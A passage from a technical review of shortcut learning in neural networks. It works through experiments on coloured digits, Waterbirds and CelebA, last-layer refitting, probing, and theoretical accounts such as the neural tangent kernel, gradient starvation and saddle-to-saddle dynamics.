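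4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Repeat step 4 on random balanced subsets and average the weights.

When the core feature determines the label, the new last layer is also a probe for that feature. If it classifies conflicting images well, the core feature must already have been linearly decodable from *e*(*x*), because the rest of the network has not changed.

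### Recovering digits from a network that follows colour

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, using five colours and five classes of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). They trained a small convolutional network and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and colour.

| Aligned images in training | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer |
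|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When 95% of the images were aligned, the bias lowered the network's accuracy by 53.7 points, and refitting the last layer recovered 50.8 of them. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from that layer's weights. When 99.5% were aligned, a gap of 14 points remained after refitting, so the network had probably learned the digits less well.

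The last row is harder to interpret. Colour matched every training label, so the network could fit them without learning shapes, but the refitted layer still scored 77.3%. Some of that score may come from general-purpose features, such as edge detectors, that a network would have even if it had learned only colours.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control for this on dominoes, images with an easy picture above a harder one. They trained a network only on the easy pictures, zeros and ones, and then refitted its last layer to classify the harder pictures. Its accuracy was 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. They also trained networks on the complete dominoes before refitting the last layer. When the easy picture matched every label in training, accuracy rose to 99% on sevens and nines but was similar to the control on the other two datasets.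 When the easy picture matched 95% or 99% of labels, accuracy beat the control on all three datasets and nearly equalled that of a network trained on the harder pictures alone.

A few exceptions to the correlation were therefore enough for the network to learn the photographs, which Shah and colleagues' networks ignored when the correlation was perfect. The coloured-digit experiment has no such control, so it cannot show how much of the 77.3% comes from what the network learned about digits and how much any similar network would provide.

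### Birds and backgrounds, in both roles

Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the roles of two features in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The label is usually the type of bird, and the background is the shortcut. In the reversed task, the label is the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Aligned images in training | Bird is the label: full images | Bird is the label: bird on grey | Background is the label: full images | Background is the label: background alone |
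|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |

The bird and the background did similar harm as shortcuts, unlike colour and digit. In both tasks, accuracy barely fell when the researchers removed the shortcut from the test images, so the networks could still recognise the core feature. In the standard task, the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a large background logit can outweigh the bird's logit even when the network recognises the bird correctly.

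Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds task from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. When the researchers instead trained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, the Waterbirds score was only 35.6%, so the balanced images alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds.

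However, the network could have learned these features from ImageNet rather than the biased images. Without pretraining, refitting the last layer raised the Waterbirds score from 6.9% to only 53.9%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds and obtained 88.2%. The Waterbirds results therefore mainly show that biased training preserves existing features. The CelebA results are better evidence that such training can also create them, since refitting a network that had not been pretrained gave 85.0%.

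Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses labels for the shortcut to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Refitting the last layer changed these scores to 91.1% and 90%. After refitting, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets, so these methods had mostly improved the last layer.

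Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. The network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. A training setting that reduces reliance on a shortcut may therefore change only how the output weights the network's features, and output accuracy alone cannot show whether this is the case.

### When refitting does not help

The new last layer can learn the shortcut again if the shortcut predicts the labels in the refitting data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples separately in the original training set and the refitting set. Refitting gave a large improvement only when the refitting set was better balanced than the training set. The experiments did not support their hypothesis that refitting on new examples might help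 even without better balance.

A network can still rely considerably on the shortcut after it is refitted on well-balanced data. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied domino images, in which a digit is the shortcut and a photograph is the core feature. They replaced one half of an image at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. The photograph accounted for 95.6% of the total change in a network trained without the correlation, 69.9% after ordinary biased training and 81.6% after refitting.

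Chew and Wang trace this to average pooling, which reduces each map of activations to a single number. The same map often responded to the photograph at one position and to the digit at another, so its average mixed the two. The last layer can reweight a whole map but not individual positions within it. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. On Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, their method did no better than ordinary refitting.

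*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) found similar mixing in a network trained on ImageNet and applied to Waterbirds. Linear classifiers could predict both the bird and the background well from the network's activations, but the two features did not occupy separate units. Keeping only the 100 units most focused on the bird raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier from 60.2% to 67.7%. Training a linear transformation to separate the two features, then selecting its main directions, raised it to 81.7%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, in medical images, refitting the last layer can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

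Refitting can also fail because the core feature predicts the label too weakly during training. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network in which the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η꜀², and the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance ηₛ². The predictor with the smallest training error gives the core feature a share

α = ηₛ² / (η꜀² + ηₛ²)

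of the weight. If the network has merged both features into one direction, the new last layer can only rescale the mixture. Making the core signal large enough then also amplifies the shortcut's noise. Ye and colleagues prove that refitting comes close to the best possible test error when the core noise is much smaller than the shortcut noise, but can remain far from it in the opposite case. In their experiments with dominoes, training on a noisy core feature even left the network with worse features than it had after pretraining.

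The binary Colored MNIST is one of these unfavourable cases, because colour predicts its training labels better than shape does. Kamath and colleagues calculated the predictor with the lowest squared error for this dataset, and it corresponds to a weight of about 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour. The good recovery that Kirichenko and colleagues found in their five-class version, where no labels are flipped, may therefore not extend to the binary version.

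### Boolean features of adjustable complexity

The complexity of each feature is hard to control in images, so Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used lists of +1s and −1s in *Complexity Matters*. One group of entries determines the core feature, which always gives the label, and another group determines the shortcut. The remaining entries are irrelevant. The two features agree in a fraction λ of the training examples, so λ = 0.5 means they are uncorrelated.

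They built two types of feature. A *parity* is the product of *d* entries, which gives a network no partial credit for knowing only some of them. A *staircase* is the sign of

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*_d,

which a network can learn one term at a time. Both get harder as *d* grows, parities much faster. Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on new examples at every step, so memorising could not help. During training, they measured how closely its output followed each feature, and how well each could be decoded by refitting the last layer.

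With λ = 0.9, a shortcut parity of four entries and a core parity of ten, the network followed the shortcut first and learned the core feature later. With staircases of seven and fourteen entries, it learned both features at the same time. The early phase in Nam and colleagues' experiment, when the network uses only the shortcut, therefore does not always occur.

In either case, the shortcut delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was longer for simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused one. Suppose the network has learned only the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer a probability of λ, the fraction of examples on which that answer is correct. Its error is then 1 − λ on aligned examples and λ on conflicting ones. Weighting these errors by how common each kind of example is makes the gradient for learning the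 core feature 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, or 36% at λ = 0.9 and about 4% at λ = 0.99. Even at 0.99 the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but it had an unlimited supply of examples. With limited data, slower learning was associated with worse final performance.

The hidden units divided into two groups, one with large weights on the shortcut's entries and the other with large weights on the core feature's. In image networks, Qiu and colleagues fitted the last layer to each feature separately and found that few units had large weights for both. This is weaker evidence of separation, because a unit can respond to both features even if the two classifiers rely on different units. Chew and Wang measured the effect of each half of the image directly and found that many units responded to both features.

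The shortcut did not disappear once the network had learned the core feature. At high λ, it remained decodable and its units kept large weights in the last layer, even with a penalty on the weights. At λ of about 0.6, both measures declined. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues treat the output as γ꜀ times the core feature plus γₛ times the shortcut. The loss is then proportional to

−λ log φ(γ꜀ + γₛ) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ꜀ − γₛ),

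where φ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts an output into a probability. For λ = 0.9, the best γₛ is log 9 ≈ 2.2 when γ꜀ is zero. Qiu and colleagues state that γₛ goes to zero as γ꜀ grows without limit, but minimising their formula at each fixed γ꜀ gives a value that falls only to ½ log 9 ≈ 1.1. The shortcut thus keeps some weight however strongly the network relies on the core feature.

Once γ꜀ exceeds γₛ, the output always has the sign of the core feature, and the shortcut changes only the network's confidence. A network can classify every conflicting example correctly even though its output still depends on the shortcut. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best γₛ is zero, which explains why refitting on such data works. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that refitting reduces the weights of the shortcut units relative to the core units. The formula also fits the results of Hill and colleagues, since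 refitting at an unchanged λ would leave the best γₛ unchanged.

### Equal use, unequal representation

In all these experiments, the network gives one answer, which can depend on either of two features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) instead gave each feature its own output in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. They trained a four-layer network to output the value of one entry, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. The two features were independent, and the network learned to output both perfectly on new inputs.

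The researchers then measured how much of the total variance in the activations just before the output each feature explained, using linear regression to predict every unit's activation from one feature at a time. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. In a plot of the two directions with the most variation, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

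Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A hard feature can also be computed through several intermediate steps, which spread its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the network on the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by any function of that feature's four entries. They found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, though some combinations of task, architecture and optimiser reversed them.

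These results rule out using a feature's share of the activations as a measure of reliance. Probe accuracy has a different weakness, which is that a probe may decode a feature whether or not the output uses it. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, probes could decode both features perfectly, which happened to match how the network used them. In the coloured-digit network trained with 99.5% aligned images, a refitted layer could decode digits with at least 80% accuracy for every combination of digit class and colour, although the original output was always wrong for at least one of them. A probe that beats its control shows that a feature is linearly available in the network. To find out whether the output uses the feature, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes, as Chew and Wang did by replacing half of each image.

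### Whether colour wins in learning or in weighting

When colour is the shortcut, the network still learns the digits reasonably well, and most of the lost worst-group accuracy comes from its output giving them too little weight. Refitting the output weights recovered more than 90% of that loss when between 80% and 95% of the images were aligned, and about 85% when 99.5% were.

That does not explain why ordinary training gives colour so much weight, or why digits do so little harm when the label is the colour. Differences in how the network learns the two features probably contribute. A network trained from scratch can use colour early, while it is still learning shapes, and its reliance on colour then reduces the gradient for learning shapes. On Waterbirds, where the network had already learned features for both birds and backgrounds in pretraining, exchanging their roles as label and shortcut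 made little difference. The images and networks also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the asymmetry starts with how quickly the network learns each feature and harms predictions through the last layer.

None of these studies probed for the digit in the other half of the role swap, where the network is trained to name colours. Nam and colleagues' colour-naming network made almost no mistakes, so refitting could not improve it noticeably. If a probe recovered the digit no better from such a network than from an untrained one, the digit would be harmless because the network never learned it, whereas a much better result would mean that the network had learned the digit but given it little weight.

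## Explanations from the order in which features are learned

Networks that follow colour usually still learn something about digits, but later and less well than they would without the shortcut. Researchers have proposed several theories of why these networks learn colour first and why they can keep relying on it. Most describe simplified networks, in which researchers can calculate how fast the network learns each feature.

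### The neural tangent kernel

A training step that corrects the output on one image also shifts the outputs on other images. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a correction carries over. For two images *x* and *x*′ it is

K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′),

where *f* is the network's output and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The value is large when the same changes to the weights move both outputs.

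*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses the kernel to calculate how fast the error shrinks. In the simplest case, the network outputs a single number, the labels are +1 and −1, and training minimises the squared error *L* = ½Σ(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)².

1. With small steps, gradient descent moves the weights *w* at the rate d*w*/d*t* = −η∇*L*, where η is the learning rate.
2. By the chain rule, the outputs on the training images change at the rate d*f*/d*t* = −ηK(*f* − *y*). Here, *f* and *y* are lists of all the outputs and labels, and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of images.
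3. The error *r* = *y* − *f* therefore changes at the rate d*r*/d*t* = −ηK*r*.
4. Let *v* be an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, which means that K*v* = λ*v*. The part of the error along *v* then shrinks at a rate of ηλ, so after time *t* it is exp(−ηλ*t*) times its starting value.

An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training images, such as positive on every red image and negative on every green one. The last step assumes that K stays fixed during training, which is nearly true in a very wide network, where each weight hardly moves. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that the eigenvalues of the initial kernel then determine which functions the network is biased towards, and that for common architectures these are simple functions.

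Suppose the colour pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and the digit pattern an eigenvalue of 1. The table shows how much of each error remains.

| ηt | Colour error remaining | Digit error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 3 | almost none | 5% |

At ηt = 0.3, the network has nearly finished learning colour but has barely begun to learn digits. However, the digit error shrinks at the same rate whether or not there is any colour error. With a fixed kernel and unrelated features, the network learns digits later than colour, but it still learns them.

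### When colour and digit almost coincide

In a biased training set, colour and digit are nearly the same pattern, since they differ only on the conflicting images. A small calculation shows what this changes. Let *c* and *d* be +1 or −1 for the two colours and two digit classes, let *n* be the number of training images, and suppose the kernel is

K(*x*, *x*′) = (10*cc*′ + *dd*′)/*n*, plus 0.1 if *x* and *x*′ are the same image.

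The extra 0.1 lets the network correct its output on one image without affecting any other, which is a simple form of memorising. The table shows the fully trained network's output on a new conflicting image, multiplied by the right label, so a positive number means the network is correct.

| Aligned images in training | Label is the digit | Label is the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
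| 99% | −0.32 | 0.86 |
| 99.9% | −0.75 | 0.82 |

This imaginary network always classifies colours correctly, but it misclassifies conflicting digits once exceptions are rare enough. It therefore reproduces the threshold that Barbano and colleagues found, as well as the asymmetry that Nam and colleagues found when they swapped the roles of colour and digit.

The reason is that at 99% alignment, leaving out the extra 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 10.96 and 0.036 instead of 10 and 1. The large eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that colour and digit share, and the small one to a pattern concentrated on the conflicting images, which are the only ones that show whether the label follows colour or digit. The small eigenvalue is about 0.91 × 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of conflicting images. The same factor, 4*p*(1 − *p*), slowed the learning of the core feature in the experiments of Qiu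 and colleagues.

The eigenvalue is only 0.036, against 0.1 for memorising, so about three quarters of the correction on conflicting training images is specific to those images and does not help with new ones. The network gets every training image right but learns little about digits.

The values 10, 1 and 0.1 are made up, so the calculation shows only that a fixed kernel can produce the asymmetry. Whether it does so in practice depends on whether colour has the larger eigenvalue.

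### What gives a feature a large eigenvalue

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* answers this for a linear network. The paper assumes that the inputs form round Gaussian clusters, where cluster *k* contains a share π*ₖ* of the data and has mean μ*ₖ* and variance σ*ₖ*² in every direction. The kernel of a very wide linear network is proportional to the ordinary dot product of two inputs, and its eigenvalues are

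λᵢ = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ*σ*ₖ*² + *a*ᵢ,

where the *a*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ*μ*ₖ*μ*ₖ*ᵀ. If the means are perpendicular to one another, each cluster contributes *a* = π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖². A direction therefore gets a large eigenvalue if it points towards a large cluster or a distant one.

In the paper's coloured MNIST, two aligned clusters each hold 47.5% of the images and two conflicting clusters each hold 2.5%. If the cluster means were perpendicular and equal in length, *a* would be 19 times as large for an aligned cluster as for a conflicting one. This explains why a network learns the aligned images first, but not why it does so through colour. Red 3s form a large cluster whether the label is "red" or "3", so swapping the roles of colour and digit doesn't change the cluster weights. Only the positions of the means can lead the network to learn one feature before the other. If a red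 3 is closer to a red 7 than to a green 3, the directions with large eigenvalues will mostly separate colours.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* measures pixel variance in a binary coloured MNIST where colour matches the digit class on 90% of images. Differences between the average red and average green image account for 25.43% of the total variance, while differences between the average low digit (0 to 4) and the average high digit (5 to 9) account for 16.61%.

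These figures greatly understate the gap. Most low digits are red and most high digits are green, so the average images of the two digit groups also differ in colour. With 90% alignment, this difference is 0.8 times that between the colour groups. Variance scales with the square of the difference, so colour alone should account for about 0.64 × 25.43 = 16.3 percentage points of the digit groups' figure. Shape then adds less than one percentage point.

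The paper also proves a link between pixel variance and the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. If all images have length 1, the kernel's leading eigenvectors are close to the leading principal components of the images, the directions in which they vary most. The bound on the difference is

(3/2π) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ²]/δ,

where *N* is the number of images, ρ is the greatest similarity between any two of them, and δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue included and the next one. The bound is informative only when it is below 1. Many coloured digits are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1 and δ would have to be almost half of *N*. The theorem therefore guarantees little for this dataset, although the researchers did find that the first two principal components mostly separated colours, both in the raw images and in the network's gradients.

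Another result in the same paper is a theorem about noise. It considers a feature that contributes a direction of strength β to the table of similarities between images, with random noise of strength σ added to the table. The direction can be recovered from the table's eigenvectors only if β is greater than σ, and its squared overlap with the nearest eigenvector is then 1 − σ²/β². With σ = 1, a colour direction of strength 10 has a squared overlap of 99%, while a digit direction of strength 1 cannot be recovered. Consistent with this, adding noise to the images increased the network's shortcut bias. The match is only approximate, because the theorem adds noise to the similarities rather than to the images.

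For networks that are not linear, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures a feature's availability directly from the kernel:

*A* = *g*ᵀK*g* / (‖*g*‖²‖K‖),

where *g* lists the feature's value, +1 or −1, on each training image. *A* is high when the feature lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. On coloured MNIST, after 1,000 updates of a two-layer ReLU network, colour scored higher than the digit label by about 0.10. By then, training had already changed the kernel, so this gap may partly reflect what the network had learned.

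Experiments with photographs of mostly dark cats and mostly light dogs suggest that the starting weights also matter. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, fur colour had a higher availability than the animal, and the network relied on colour. In one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the animal had the higher availability, and the network relied on the animal. However, availability failed to predict the shortcut on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. A network trained from scratch came to rely on the background, although the background had a lower availability than the bird label. The network had first learned to label every bird a landbird, the more common class, and as a result the measure did not reflect the shortcut it learned later.

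### Linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues reach a different conclusion about linear networks, proving that they have no availability bias, while ReLU networks do. Their proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained on their synthetic features, where feature *i* has amplification αᵢ and class means of ±μᵢ. They assume that examples within a class hardly vary, and they replace the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

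Their test of bias takes the function that the network learns, rescales one feature by a factor *b*, and measures how much the shape of the learned function changes. The sensitivity ζᵢ to feature *i* is a derivative of the overlap between the old and new functions at *b* = 1. For a linear network, |ζ₁| − |ζ₂| is always zero. For a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives show no difference, but the ninth gives

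|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = *C* (α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²),

where *C* is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the weaker predictor wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and an effect that first appears in the ninth derivative could be very small.

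The linear result is narrower than it sounds, because the measure has to be zero. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction (the counterpart of an eigenvector for a continuous range of inputs), so rescaling a feature makes the learned function larger or smaller but cannot change its shape. The eigenfunction itself weights the hidden value *z*ᵢ in proportion to αᵢ²μᵢ, which strongly favours an amplified feature. The linear networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments still showed little bias, probably because the classes overlapped there and the network had to weight the features correctly to separate them.

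*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, on the other hand, finds that even linear networks prefer the shortcut. Its result concerns the linear function with the lowest squared error. If the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, the function gives the direction of cluster *k* a weight of size

π*ₖ*/(*V* + π*ₖ*),

where *V* is the average variance within clusters. If *V* is 0.1, the weight is 0.83 for a cluster holding 47.5% of the data and 0.20 for one holding 2.5%. If *V* is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. Hermann and colleagues assume tiny variances, which removes this effect.

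The two papers also use different baselines. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as reliance on a shortcut beyond that of the best classifier. The weights above come from the best linear predictor, so a linear network could rely on a shortcut as this formula describes and still have no shortcut bias by their definition. The results are compatible, but neither supports the claim that linear networks generally avoid shortcuts.

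### Gradient starvation

With squared error and a fixed kernel, the network learns each eigenvector independently. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is not true with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Once the network can classify an image confidently using one feature, that image contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network learns little about the image's other features.

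Let *m* be the output on an image multiplied by its label, so that *m* is large for a confident correct answer. The image pushes on the weights with strength 1/(1 + *e*ᵐ), which is 0.5 at the start, when *m* is 0. If colour alone brings *m* to 5 on aligned images, their push falls to 0.0067, while on conflicting images *m* is −5 and the push rises to 0.993. With 99.5% of images aligned, the average push is then about 0.012, or 2.3% of its initial value, and almost half of it comes from the 0.5% of images that conflict.

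To define the effect exactly, the researchers multiply each image's gradient by its label and split the resulting table into separate directions, which they call features. Feature *j* has strength *s*ⱼ, and the trained network's response to it is *z*ⱼ. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing *s*₁² lowers the final value of *z*₂. The researchers prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features whenever *s*₁ is larger than *s*₂. Their proof assumes two classes, a very wide network and cross-entropy with weight decay, and it uses an approximation that holds when the weight decay is small compared with the features' strengths. An example on the project website for *Gradient Starvation* keeps *s*₂ at 2 and raises *s*₁ from 2 to 8. The network then learns the first feature faster and largely fails to learn the second.

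Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability. This matters for a role swap because changing the labels can change *s*₁ and *s*₂ even though the images stay the same.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. When the researchers shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored the vertical dimension almost entirely. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, Adam and longer training did not restore the curved boundary.

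### Spectral decoupling

The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the outputs:

loss = Σ log(1 + *e*^(−*m*ᵢ)) + (κ/2) Σ *m*ᵢ²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can no longer reduce the loss indefinitely by becoming more confident about colour, which leaves more of the gradient for other features. In the theoretical model, the responses to different features stop affecting one another.

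The researchers tested it on the binary Colored MNIST, where colour usually points to the wrong label at test time. To see what each network had learned, they also tested with grey digits, which keep only the shape, and blank coloured images, which keep only the colour.

| Training method | Colour only | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.4% | 23.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 9.4% | 67.2% |

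On blank coloured images, both networks followed colour and were therefore almost always wrong. The network from ordinary training was almost certain of its answers, with an average entropy of 0.00, while the network trained with spectral decoupling was less certain, with an average entropy of 0.41. When a digit was present, shape could outweigh colour in the spectral decoupling network. If both networks follow colour and shape whenever the two agree, the scores on coloured digits imply that the network from ordinary training follows shape in about 21% of conflicts, and the spectral decoupling network in about 88%.

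This result is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the settings using the test environment. Colour is also the better predictor in training, so the lack of a gradient for shape cannot be the only reason an ordinarily trained network relies on colour.

The theoretical optimum does not describe the trained network either. The penalised loss has a separate term for each image, so a sufficiently flexible network would minimise it by giving every image the same positive *m*, and would therefore classify every training image correctly, including those with flipped labels. The trained network classified only 70.0% of the training images correctly, fewer than a rule based only on colour would. Something else, such as the strength of the penalty or when training stopped, must help to explain why it used shape.

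Starvation is also only partial when the training set contains exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover digits well by refitting the last layer of a network that followed colour, so the network had received enough gradient to learn a good deal about the digits. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that shortcut learning also occurs under squared error and spectral decoupling, so overconfidence cannot be its only cause.

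### Learning in stages

A network's kernel changes as it learns, and a fixed kernel leaves out this important part of training. If the weights start very small, learning often happens in stages. The loss stays almost level, drops quickly as the network learns something, and then levels off again. During each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle* learning.

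Two unrelated features and a linear network are enough to show the difference. Let *u* be the share of a feature that the network has learned, and let λ be its eigenvalue in the earlier example. If a single weight connects the feature to the output,

d*u*/d*t* = ηλ(1 − *u*),

which gives the same exponential decay as the fixed kernel. If the signal passes through two weights that start equal and multiply each other,

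d*u*/d*t* = 2η√λ *u*(1 − *u*).

The extra factor *u* makes learning very slow at first, because each weight can grow only in proportion to the other. Suppose the eigenvalues are again 10 for colour and 1 for digit, and the two weights start with a product of 0.001. When the two-layer network has learned 95% of colour, it has learned only about 1.5% of the digit, compared with 26% for a one-layer network. Starting with a product of one millionth reduces the two-layer figure to about 0.01%. The second layer thus turns a difference in speed into nearly separate stages, with a saddle point where the network has learned colour but not yet the digit.

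*Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, 2026) extends this explanation beyond a single type of network. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that deep ReLU networks have a low-rank bias as they escape the first saddle, meaning that their weights initially grow in only a few directions.

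*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* also studies the period when the weights are small. During that period, a simpler function approximates the training dynamics. This function depends on the data but not on the number of hidden units, and its highest and lowest points correspond to the features that the network learns. Unlike most such results, this one needs no special assumptions about the structure of the data. It proves that a simplicity bias exists but does not identify which features the network will learn, so it cannot by itself predict that the network will favour colour over shape.

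*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a more specific theorem. If one direction separates the classes linearly, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction, no matter how many other, more complex features also predict the label. This fits the behaviour of Shah and colleagues' networks, which used the digit and ignored the photograph. The theorem applies less well to coloured digits when some of them don't follow the colour pattern, because colour alone then does not separate the classes.

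### A linear shortcut and an XOR signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, allow the shortcut to disagree with the label in some examples and do not assume a fixed kernel. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. Under this XOR rule, neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share *p* of examples. The remaining entries are random.

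They train both layers of a ReLU network with SGD, using new examples at every step. Their theorem assumes a large *d*, small initial weights, large batches, a small learning rate and a sufficiently wide network. Exceptions must also be very rare, with *p* much smaller than 1/log *d*. Under these conditions, the network almost surely reaches a point where its accuracy is close to 100% on aligned examples and close to 0% on conflicting ones. By then it has trained for about as long as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

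The proof follows the weights through three phases:

1. *Alignment.* In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's weight on the output.
2. *Rapid growth.* The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow by a similar factor per step, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so the shortcut has a large head start.
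3. *Suppression.* The network becomes confident on aligned examples, and their gradients shrink. The shortcut weights keep growing slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially weaker.

The last phase resembles gradient starvation, but here it follows from the full training process of a nonlinear network. The head start also gives "simple" a concrete meaning. The network can improve its predictions by changing a single weight on *x*₃, but a weight on *x*₁ is useful only together with one on *x*₂.

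The theorem does not apply if *p* stays constant as *d* grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case for a single idealised unit. The shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches the odds that it is right, at *m* = log[(1 − *p*)/*p*]. The conflicting examples then balance the aligned ones, and the XOR weights start to grow at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/*p*]. The table shows when the XOR weights overtake the shortcut weights if the XOR weights start at 0.01. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

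| Conflicting examples | Growth rate of XOR weights | Time to overtake shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% makes the network take about 30 times as long to prefer the XOR rule. These times are not forecasts for whole networks. In a simulation with *d* = 100, ten hidden units and 10% exceptions, the shortcut still greatly suppressed the XOR signal. With more exceptions, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

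Digits are also easier than XOR in one respect. The average low digit differs slightly from the average high digit, so individual pixels carry some information about the label on their own. Colour is therefore likely to have a smaller head start over shape than in the theorem.

### Whether the theorems predict the role swap

None of these theorems mentions colours and digits, so whether they predict the role swap depends on which feature counts as stronger or simpler. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition that is easy to apply in both directions. They assume a very wide network and inputs with separate core and shortcut parts, whose strengths are β*꜀* and β*ₛ*. If a share *q* of the training examples is aligned and

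β*ₛ*(2*q* − 1) > β*꜀*,

then, early in training, the network can be expected to classify aligned examples correctly and conflicting ones incorrectly.

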